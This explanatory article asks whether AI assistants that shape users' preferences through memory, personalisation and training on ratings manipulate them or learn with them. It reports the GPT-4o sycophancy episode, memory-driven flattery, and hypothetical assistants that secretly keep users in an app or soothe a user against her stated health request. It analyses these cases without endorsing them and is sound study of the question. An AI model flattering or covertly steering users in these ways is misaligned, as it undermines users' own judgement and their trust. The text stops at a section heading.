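# Whether AI assistants that shape user preferences over time amount to manipulation or mutual learning

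## How do a user and an AI assistant change each other over time?

An AI assistant can change a user's beliefs, desires and habits over months of use, while the user's messages and ratings change the assistant. Some writers see this as manipulation or behaviour modification, and others see it as mutual learning, in which both sides come to understand more and can correct each other.

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks for a user across many sessions. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly users of its assistant, ChatGPT, at the end of September 2026, according to *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an article on the Austrian news site Kosmo. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues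 (2024) expected people to use such systems as counsellors and companions and to consult them when choosing life goals, so that the systems would influence "who we want to be and to become".

### Preferences, beliefs and habits

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Researchers can infer it from what the person chooses, ask for it directly, or ask what the person endorses after thinking it over, and these methods can give different answers. Someone might pick the shorter of two email drafts every time, tell the assistant they want thorough ones, and on reflection wish they still wrote their own emails.

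Unlike a preference, a belief can be true or false. If a user starts asking the assistant about tax law because she now thinks it knows more than her brother does, a new belief has produced a new preference, and someone could check that belief. She may also open the app out of habit, because she opened it yesterday, without ranking it above her brother. Her behaviour looks the same in each case, so a log of her questions does not show whether a preference, a belief or a habit changed.

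Preferences also change without any influence from software. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users over months of conversation, draws on psychological research on how preferences shift with experience and major life events. Real chats don't show a user's underlying preference or when and why it changed, so *HorizonBench* creates artificial users with known preferences, applies life events to them, and generates conversations that reflect the changes. No such record exists for real users, so a different preference after six months is, by itself, weak evidence that the assistant caused the change.

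### Within a conversation: context

The fastest part of the feedback loop happens within a single conversation. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while it answers, but its context, the text it receives as input, grows with every message. If the user writes "shorter, and don't apologise", the next draft changes because that instruction is now part of the input. Without a memory feature, the adjustment is lost when the user opens a new chat.

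Users do a lot of the adjusting. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which analyses real conversations as possible training material, 83.15% of users' messages after the fifth turn repeat an earlier request and add feedback.

The user's requests change over time, and sometimes what the user wants changes too. A person who rejects three drafts of a resignation letter may have known from the start what tone she wanted, or she may have worked it out by reacting to the drafts. In the second case, the drafts she happened to see had some influence on the tone she settled on.

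### Across sessions: memory and personalisation

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines personalisation as a process in which an AI system adapts its behaviour to information it has or can infer about a user. This usually doesn't change the model's parameters. Instead, the product keeps notes on the user and adds them to the context of each new chat. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes another method, which computes a direction $v_u$ from a user's past conversations and adds $\alpha v_u$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen strength, to the model's internal activations while it writes. This tilts the answer towards the user's revealed preferences. Because the vector isn't readable text, the user can't read and correct it as she could a note.

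OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes three designs for ChatGPT's memory. In April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. From April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming also curated memories from the chat history without the user asking. The 2026 design builds on that process and updates notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip later describes a past one. OpenAI's definition of preferences includes both explicit instructions and facts that only imply what is relevant, such as living near San Francisco.

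One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how memory changes the options an assistant gives a user who wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the assistant suggests gardens, old neighbourhoods, hawker centres and perhaps a beach. When it has notes on the user's interest in wildlife photography and dislike of cramped seating, it devotes a day to a bird park and a night safari, ranks hawker centres last, and advises skipping the resort island unless the user wants a beach. The second plan clearly fits the user's existing preferences better, but it offers fewer experiences that might lead to new preferences.

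Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. Switching memory off does not delete old chats, though, and Kosmo notes that ChatGPT can use them again if the user switches memory back on.

Stored memory can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a test with generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, assistants with a memory system were more sycophantic than assistants that received the earlier chats, and the step that extracts memories from the chats raised sycophancy substantially. A plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's opinion and drops the correction that followed it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some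 models but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles.

The most direct evidence of change in the user comes from the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. They had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile from an intake survey, and a control group's model received nothing personal. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session (by about 0.15 scale points a day, a small effect), rated it as more competent and useful, and reported taking more of its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness grow faster, but it had some narrower effects. For example, the rate at which people disclosed personal details rose faster when the model had summaries of earlier sessions, although this finding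 was exploratory and people's own reports of disclosure showed no such difference.

After the five days, participants in the memory and control groups reported feeling less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while the survey group showed no such drop for friends and experts. These results are suggestive, but the study had no group that went without AI, so the drop may have come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships rather than from using the assistant. Five days is also much shorter than six months. The results do support the conclusion that repeated use accounted for more of the measured change than anything the system had stored about the person.

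### Across model versions: ratings and retraining

The slowest part of the loop changes the assistant's parameters for everyone who uses the new version. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers take a model that can already continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ at $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. Finally, the assistant writes answers,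 the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The scores reflect what people chose when they compared two answers, which need not match what they would endorse later.

The feedback can come from paid annotators or from users during ordinary use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists possible signals: heart reactions, thumbs up or down, the mood of the next message, whether the user continues the chat, and whether the user returns the next day. Conversations can also be used for training. РБК-Украина's *ChatGPT вас не забыл*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that once a user saves a temporary chat, the account's standard rules apply to it, including any permission to train future models on its content.

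*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) documents a full version of this cycle at Meta. The team deployed a model, logged and filtered millions of conversations, trained reward models on annotators' comparisons and user behaviour, then updated the model and deployed it again. It produced 15 versions this way between January 2024 and September 2025. In seven-day trials on randomly chosen groups of users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Annotators' judgements remained the main reward because behavioural signals were noisy. Only two of the signals the team tried, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes, were consistent enough to help select training data.

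The product offered social chat with invented characters, and the team openly aimed to increase engagement, so its results do not apply directly to an assistant that drafts contracts. They do show that, in practice, users' behavior can change a model and the changed model can in turn change how users behave. They do not show whether users engaged more because each version better fitted their existing tastes or because their tastes had shifted.

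On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind its general assistant ChatGPT, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The small group who tried it before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

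Users also change this quickly, though the evidence is thinner. In the same review, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before, and that AI and society had "co-evolved". This is a company's observation about its own customers, with no comparison group. Users may also change how they give feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* predicts that they will comment more if they know that models learn from their comments.

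### The coevolution account

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of such loops. It defines coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, which leaves open whether either side benefits. In the loop it describes, users' choices produce data, developers train a system on that data, and the system's suggestions influence the users' next choices, which start the cycle again.

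Suggestions have always influenced people, as Pedreschi and colleagues grant, with librarians and friends among their examples. They argue that AI magnifies five features of the process at once:

- pervasiveness, because recommendations sit in every online platform
- persuasiveness, in the sense that suggestions fit the individual closely (which is a different matter from giving reasons)
- traceability, because platforms keep a record of suggestions and of the choices that followed
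- speed, because developers can retrain systems with little or no human oversight
- complexity, because huge numbers of users and products interact

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues) bases its account of how people and AI change each other on recommender systems, the algorithms that suggest posts, products, songs or routes. The 2023 preprint explains this focus by saying that, among AI applications, recommenders had unprecedented influence over human behaviour. The journal version includes text-generating AI but sets aside one-to-one systems such as educational tutors, noting that these "can scale up".

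Much of this carries over to assistants. The loop has the same steps, assistants now have a number of users comparable to a large platform's, and a chat history reveals more than a list of clicks because users often explain themselves in it. The speed carries over only partly. Memory can update in the background between sessions, but the model itself changes more slowly. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, each after a round of tests and human review.

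Other parts fit assistants less well. A recommender ranks existing items, which the user can choose or ignore. An assistant composes its answer, and the user can ask why, object, and get a revised one, so influence can work through reasons far more than a ranked list allows. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrows users' interests, while some randomness and a larger pool of items slow the narrowing. The Singapore plan follows a similar pattern, but the study modeled users choosing among listed items, so its result may not hold for users who can ask an assistant for something unexpected.

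They also point out that most studies record what users chose but not the suggestions that came before, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. To see influence in both directions, researchers would need the suggestions, reactions and retraining for each round of the loop. Studies of assistants also lack this full record. Akbulut and colleagues followed suggestions and reactions over several days, but the system accumulated only memory. Nie and colleagues followed retraining over many rounds, but measured engagement rather than what users had come to want.

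### Six months with an assistant

Suppose a woman starts using an assistant in January to draft work emails. She tells it to cut the apologies, and the memory feature saves the instruction. In March she asks how to answer a colleague who keeps passing his work to her, and a week later whether she should look for another job. By May she is asking whether to move in with her partner, and the stored notes cover the colleague, the job and the partner. Meanwhile, the developer has released a new version of the model, trained partly on users' ratings, including a few of hers. When she faces a hard decision in July, she would rather ask the assistant than the friend she used to call.

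Her chosen preference has changed, and she would say so if asked. She might or might not endorse the change after thinking about it. It may come from a belief that the advice has been good so far, or mostly from habit, since the phone is in her hand at midnight and the friend is asleep. Writers on both sides can accept all of this.

On the manipulation reading, she changed because of influences she never had a chance to assess. The assistant was always available and agreed with her more readily than a friend would have, and its developer had trained it on signs of approval. Every step was small, and nobody ever argued to her that she should rely on her friend less. If she had seen the whole path in January, she might have refused it. Her contentment in July settles little, since the same process produced it and the company gains when she comes back.

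On the mutual-learning reading, the user treated the assistant as sensible people treat a new colleague. She tried it on small things where she could check the results, and trusted it with larger ones once it had done well. She corrected it, and its answers came to fit her better. It raised questions about the job that she had not thought of, and she kept some of its advice and rejected the rest. She now knows more about what she wants from work and which kinds of question the assistant handles well. People have always changed whom they ask as they learned who was helpful, and a preference that changes with experience in this way is her own.

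## What separates manipulation from persuasion, habituation and behaviour modification?

Whether the assistant manipulated the woman in the six-month example depends partly on what happened to her and partly on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. They agree more about persuasion and coercion. Persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons or evidence they can assess. Coercion leaves someone only one acceptable option, as a robber with a gun does, and it depends on the victim thinking clearly enough to see this. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two, but so does a lot of influence that nobody would call manipulation. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes a hypothetical mental-health assistant that sways its patients by appealing to social stereotypes. This is neither persuasion nor coercion, but as the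 post points out, that alone does not make it manipulation.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) offers a useful set of test cases. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and his reasons have not changed her mind. He might then charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag, warn her that her friends will disapprove, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. People ordinarily call most of these tactics manipulation, and a good definition should cover those but not ordinary advice.

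What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions. If Irving is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, few people would say he shouldn't have done it. Most philosophers therefore don't make wrongness part of the definition. So even if the assistant did manipulate the woman, it would take a further argument to show that this was wrong, and influence that isn't manipulation could still be bad for her.

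### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

One familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This describes subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a hidden message makes viewers buy a drink without considering whether to, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly works much less well. The idea fits Irving's nagging badly, because Tonya deliberates throughout, including about the nagging itself.

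Defenders can loosen the idea and say that manipulation is any non-rational influence on a decision, but that definition is too broad. Graphic smoking warnings that tell smokers nothing new would count as manipulation, and so would dressing up for a job interview. If defenders reply that some emotional appeals are rational, they have to say which ones, and that is more or less the question they started with. The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a better version, in which the manipulator exploits the victim's ability to respond to reasons, rather than bypassing it, so that she responds badly. It is still unclear which reasons matter, because what is good for her, what is morally right and what she cares about can conflict.

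On the trickery account, manipulation means getting someone to adopt a faulty mental state. That state may be a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its cause, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters for the decision. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who feeds Othello false beliefs and groundless suspicions. The hard case for this account is a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parent who gives in knows exactly what the teenager is doing and believes nothing false, yet many people would say the teenager manipulated the parent.

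Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about who decides whether a mental state is faulty. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators know their reasons are bad, while others ask only whether the reasons are in fact bad. The difference seldom matters between two people, but it does with an assistant. Suppose that training on users' ratings has led a model to praise mediocre plans. A user's confidence in her plan is then in fact faulty, though perhaps no human or machine ever judged it faulty.

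Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on informed consent in medicine, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it because refusing would be awkward. On this account, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. That covers nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, but not Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

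Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Robert Noggle's answer is that both induce a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. That may not be true of every parent pressured into buying a phone, since some could reasonably decide that a quiet evening is worth the price. Shlomo Cohen gives up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects the target does not want. Cases can have more or fewer of these features. This fits the way people use the word, but it leaves many cases, probably including most of those involving assistants, without a yes or no answer.

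### Must the influence be hidden?

The most influential account of manipulation in writing about digital technology is that it is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. They count influence as hidden when the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so.

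A strength of this account is that it explains why manipulation threatens a person's control over her own life, since people cannot refuse or argue with influence they do not notice. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and from coercion such as robbery, because persuaders and robbers act openly. And it seems to describe assistants well. The woman in the example sees every answer, but she does not see why the memory feature kept one of her remarks and dropped another, or how other users' ratings shaped the tone of the advice.

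Writers differ about what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering someone towards a goal that the person doesn't know about. A user might know that the company wants her to renew her subscription but not notice which phrases make her more likely to do so. Or she might notice the flattery but not know its purpose.

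In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He borrows one case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels. In another of Klenk's cases, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She understands the targeting and the profit motive, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

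Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, also deny that manipulation must be covert. They count it as manipulation whenever someone tries to change a person's behaviour by undermining her power to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals, for instance by preying on emotions or cognitive biases. A casino does this covertly when it keeps clocks out of its gaming rooms, but a manipulator can also be entirely transparent, because many biases work just as well on people who know about them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a useful proxy because more covert influence is on average more manipulative, though the proxy fails for guilt trips.

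Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, come closer to defending the hidden-influence view. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't, so only people who don't know about it are manipulated. Janice doesn't fit this scheme. She gave in without really agreeing, which would make her coerced, but the definition of coercion they cite says a coercer leaves only one acceptable option, and going to New York was still acceptable.

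Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, although the salesman does the same thing either way. Victims could then be at fault for not looking harder, and governments would be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples, because "deceive" works the same way. A liar whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive, but nobody concludes that the lie was innocent or that gullible people are to blame.

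The guilt trip shows that manipulation can be open, but the hidden-influence view is still partly right. Benn and Lazar themselves object to advertising tailored to the individual when it conceals a fact that would make it less effective, such as that other people are seeing a quite different pitch for the same product. This suggests asking whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it, which researchers can test. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* comes close to testing this by examining whether disclosing a manipulation reduces the shift in users' beliefs.

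### Indifference to whether a person sees reasons

Klenk's own definition depends on what the manipulator cares about. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method shows the person whatever reasons there are for doing so. Janice's father may well have good reasons to worry about New York, but he still manipulates her, because he picks guilt for its effect and would have picked it even if it had shown her nothing about the city. Klenk first called this careless influence. In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and manipulators can plan with great care.

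The definition gives a usable test for product features. Klenk takes the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends to its users, and asks whether the designers would have chosen them even if they had revealed no reasons to be mindful. If they would have, because what they wanted was more use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's text gets the answer the wrong way round at this point, but the definition leaves no doubt.)

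This arguably makes far too much influence manipulative, since most sellers do not care whether their methods reveal a buyer's reasons, as long as the buyer buys. Klenk accepts this result and replies that manipulation is not always bad. That is consistent, but calling an assistant manipulative is then much less alarming, because the corner shop also manipulates its customers every day.

Another difficulty is that Klenk's definition can count good arguments as manipulation because of how they were chosen. A charity might test twenty appeals and send out the one that raises the most money, which happens to contain accurate figures on how many lives a donation saves. Donors get excellent reasons to give, but by this definition the charity has manipulated them, because it would have sent a picture of a sad child if that had raised more. Some people will find this absurd. Others will think it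 identifies exactly what is worrying about a machine that optimises for results, since the picture may well raise more next month.

An assistant trained on approval is much like the charity. Its reward model gives high scores to both clear explanations and pleasant evasions if people like them. Developers can change this by telling annotators to prefer accurate answers that set out the reasons, and to the extent that they do, their methods are no longer indifferent. So on Klenk's account, whether an assistant manipulates its users depends largely on annotation guidelines they never see.

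### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Klenk's definition also requires someone with an aim. For an assistant, that could be the developer, but a system can develop behaviour that nobody wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever increase engagement. The algorithm could easily end up with features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them.

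Even among humans, requiring intention looks too strict. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts. Manne thinks Joan manipulates them even though she doesn't consciously intend to. For Marcia Baron, it is enough that the manipulator aims to get what they want from another person and is reckless about how. Small children also manipulate their parents long before they can form elaborate plans.

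For machines, philosophers have offered roughly these answers:

- Manipulation needs no intention at all, so software can manipulate.
- It does need an intention, so software cannot, whatever it does to people.
- Software can manipulate in a looser sense, or exert influence that is merely like manipulation.
- The software manipulates if its designers took too little care to prevent it.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that a substitute for intention might be found in the designers, the product's purpose, the user or foreseeable effects. It notes that foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, another of the Cardiff posts, excludes only accidental influence and sorts the rest into types, with recommender systems and generative AI in mind.

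OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users, though by the company's account nobody had intended it to. If manipulation requires intention, this was a defect and not manipulation. If negligence is enough, the answer depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen this, given that testers had seemed to like the new version before its release. Users received the same unwarranted praise under either definition, so intention seems to matter mostly for deciding whom to blame and for predicting what a system will do once someone blocks its first method.

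### Four dimensions for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues are interested in that kind of prediction. They set aside cases where people deliberately use AI to manipulate others, and describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They treat these as components of possible definitions and don't offer a final one.

Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram whose nodes are the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows showing what affects what. Suppose that at each step $t$ the system observes a user's state $s_t$, chooses an output $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. If it maximises the sum $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots$, a path leads from $a_t$ through the user's next state $s_{t+1}$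 to the next reward $r_{t+1}$, so the system can gain by changing the user.

Carroll and colleagues raise several problems with making incentives part of the definition. A system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training to discover the behaviour. In principle, a system with random settings could also manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive. The training data matters as well as the objective, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages it was trained on. The diagrams also assume clean boundaries between a person's beliefs and preferences, which may not exist, especially in the system's own representation of the person. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives crucial in practice, because changing them is a way to prevent manipulation, and they expect training incentives to cause much of the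 manipulative behaviour that systems learn.

In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. Hal Ashton's criteria, which they cite, are more specific. A system intends a result through an action if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that the action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because researchers cannot simply read off its picture of the world. But leaving intent out of the definition also causes problems. A system trying random actions during training might once do something covert and harmful that happened to serve its objective, and it would be odd to call that manipulation if the system never did it again.

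Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. It is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a particular influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes, and both users and designers may be wrong about how the system works. It is also not obvious how much users would have to know for an influence not to count as covert. If they must understand the training process, almost every assistant is covert for almost everyone, and the criterion no longer distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence.

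The remaining factor is harm. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, so judging harm requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the woman in July with the woman in January isn't enough, because she might have changed anyway, and for the better. Researchers have instead tried to estimate "natural shifts", the changes that would have occurred without the system. But it is hard to define what "without the system" means, since she might have called her friend, used a rival assistant, or brooded alone. A natural shift can also be bad.

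Harm can also be too small to notice at any one time. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes this point about feeds that keep people scrolling when they would rather stop. On a single evening, a person may lose only the time to do a load of laundry, but over a long period the lost time can add up to years. Missed phone calls to a friend could add up in the same way.

Some writers avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence on users as manipulation, whether or not it harms anyone. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn. The system has an incentive to change what the students believe, and would be useless without it. A person can also ask to be influenced, for example by telling a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics.

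### Habituation and behaviour modification

Behaviour modification is the deliberate shaping of conduct by controlling cues and rewards, whatever the person thinks about it. It works mainly through operant conditioning, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied in rats and pigeons. A hungry rat presses a lever by accident and receives a food pellet. It then presses more often, and if pellets come only while a light is on, it learns to press when the light comes on. When the pellets stop, the rat gradually stops pressing, but it continues much longer if the pellets had been arriving unpredictably, say after every tenth press on average. A developer using this mechanism on people would choose the cue (a notification), the behaviour (opening the app) and the reward (a warm or surprising message), and adjust them until people opened the app more often.

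Habituation here means change that comes from repetition and familiarity, without any argument. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly, for a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The broader sense includes habits, where a familiar situation triggers an action without a fresh decision, and the common tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Someone who has asked an assistant about every awkward email for months may turn to it automatically when the next one arrives.

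Habituation and behaviour modification can involve the same process in the user. Habits form faster when an action is rewarded, and a quick, useful answer from an assistant works as a reward whether or not anyone planned it as one. It becomes behaviour modification when somebody controls the cues and rewards in order to change the person's conduct. A researcher who studied only the user, and not the developer, might therefore be unable to distinguish the two.

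Persuasion is easier to distinguish from habituation and behaviour modification, at least in principle. If a person was persuaded that an assistant knows tax law, showing her that it gets tax law wrong should change her mind. Conduct produced by behaviour modification should fade after the rewards stop, though slowly if they were irregular. A habit should respond more to a change of surroundings, such as a holiday without the phone, than to a counterargument. These tests are imperfect, since people cling to beliefs after the evidence for them has gone and rationalise their habits, but they do show that the same preference can be sustained in quite different ways.

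Behaviour modification need not be manipulative. A user who installs an app to make herself meditate, and who chooses the reminders and rewards, has set up her own conditioning and knows how it works. Yet conditioning is one of the clearest examples of manipulation if manipulation means bypassing deliberation, and the philosopher Eric Cave's account of manipulation through unconscious motives includes crude behavioural conditioning. The user's conditioning seems not to be manipulative because she chose it beforehand. It is less clear whether approving of the change only afterwards would also make it non-manipulative.

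Habituation is hard to classify because most of the accounts look for a fault in the influencer or in the resulting state of mind, and there may be neither. It may happen without anyone deceiving, pressuring or aiming at anything, and without an argument that anyone could check. The assistant was useful and available, and the woman got used to it. The bypassing account does apply, because she never considered whom to ask. But it applies equally to brushing her teeth every night without thinking about it, which nobody regards as manipulation.

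People form habits around any useful tool they use often, so AI assistants will inevitably create some, but this does not entitle developers to cultivate them. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, make a similar argument from inevitability. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded subway train are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes.

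An intermediate case is one where nobody cultivates habits but the process selects for them anyway. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining a system on short-term measures might push it towards long-term strategies that increase profits, without any person or program planning this. Nie and colleagues showed that a company can run such a loop, though they did not measure habit. If users return more often partly out of habit, a developer that keeps the versions users return to will tend to keep the more habit-forming ones. After a few rounds it becomes harder to call the result accidental, especially if the developer has noticed it.

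### The six-month example, one fact at a time

The table below starts from a simple version of the example and changes one fact at a time. In every version, by July the woman prefers the assistant to the friend she used to call, and the developer trains the model partly on ratings and on whether users return. In the starting version (mere convenience), the assistant gives accurate answers, doesn't flatter her, and says nothing about whom she should ask. In the second, the developer has secretly instructed the assistant to keep personal questions in the app because longer use earns it money, so the assistant never suggests calling the friend, though everything it says is true. In the third, the assistant praises her judgement more than it deserves, though nobody planned this. In the last, the assistant openly argues that it is the better source for questions about work, gives evidence she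 can check, and mentions what the friend does better.

| Criterion | Mere convenience | Hidden commercial aim | Flattery | Open argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reasoning (strict sense) | Yes, where habit decides | No, she still deliberates | No, she still deliberates | No |
| Tricks her into a faulty mental state | No | Yes, she takes the advice to be neutral | Yes in fact, though perhaps nobody judged it faulty | No |
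| Puts pressure on her | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability (Susser and colleagues) | No, nobody exploits anything | Yes, if it exploits her trust | Only while she fails to notice, and only if someone intends it | No |
| Indifference to showing her reasons (Klenk) | Only if the developer sought daily use for any reason at all | Yes | Yes, if the developer sought approval for any reason at all | Only if any message that worked would have done |
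| Undermines her power to decide, in order to change her behaviour (Benn and Lazar) | No such purpose | Yes, if the omissions set back her own goals | Yes, if someone uses it for that purpose, even if she notices | No |
| Incentive (Carroll and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent of the system | No | Yes, if it plans around the instruction | Unknown without a look inside the model | Yes, it openly tries to change her mind |
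| Covertness | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Harm | Depends on what she lost with the friend | The same, plus any worse advice | The same, plus misplaced confidence | Depends on what she lost with the friend |

The accounts come closest to agreeing that the hidden commercial aim is manipulation, but two of them still don't cover it, because she deliberates throughout and no one makes it unpleasant for her to call the friend. The pressure row is empty because none of the changes makes any of her options more unpleasant. An assistant that acted hurt whenever she logged off would count as pressure.

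The disputes about intention and covertness affect whether flattery counts as manipulation. Suppose a user realises that her assistant praises everyone, but she still enjoys the praise. Susser and colleagues hold that the manipulation ends when she notices, while Benn and Lazar hold that it can continue, provided that someone is using the praise to change what she does. If the praise is a by-product of training, it counts as manipulation only on accounts that don't require an intention or that accept the developer's negligence in its place.

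Incentives do not distinguish the four versions, because a developer that rewards return visits has rewarded all of them. Harm distinguishes them only slightly, since she has lost the same contact with the same friend in each. Intent is a misleading test in one respect, because the system that argues openly is most clearly trying to change her mind, yet most people would find it the least objectionable.

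Mere convenience and open argument look harmless on nearly every row. Klenk's account is the exception in both cases, because it makes the answer depend on why the developer kept the feature. A sound argument could have survived training because it gave users good reasons or because it kept them in the app, and she would see the same text either way. The developer could also have kept the assistant's constant availability for either reason. She cannot tell which reason applied by rereading her conversations, because that depends on what the developer rewarded and which versions it discarded.

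## Does training reward an assistant for changing what its users want?

An assistant whose developer scores it on user satisfaction can raise its score by getting better at giving people what they want, or by changing them until they want something easier to provide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2021 Reith Lectures that something like the second had happened on social media. In the account quoted by the New Statesman (2021), designers expected algorithms that maximise clicks to show users more of what they already liked. Russell claimed that the algorithms instead learned to make users more predictable, because it is easier to find things that predictable people will click on, and that people with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable.

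The idea that training rewards an assistant for changing what its users want combines two claims, that the incentive exists and that real algorithms have acted on it. The first is hard to deny, because if changing users raises the score, a system that is good enough at raising its score will change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender that maximises its results over a long period has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The second claim needs separate evidence, because learning someone's existing tastes is usually much easier than altering them.

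*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to assistants. In its example, Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for fast food. Its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but ends up truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the original request.

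### The dynamic-reward model

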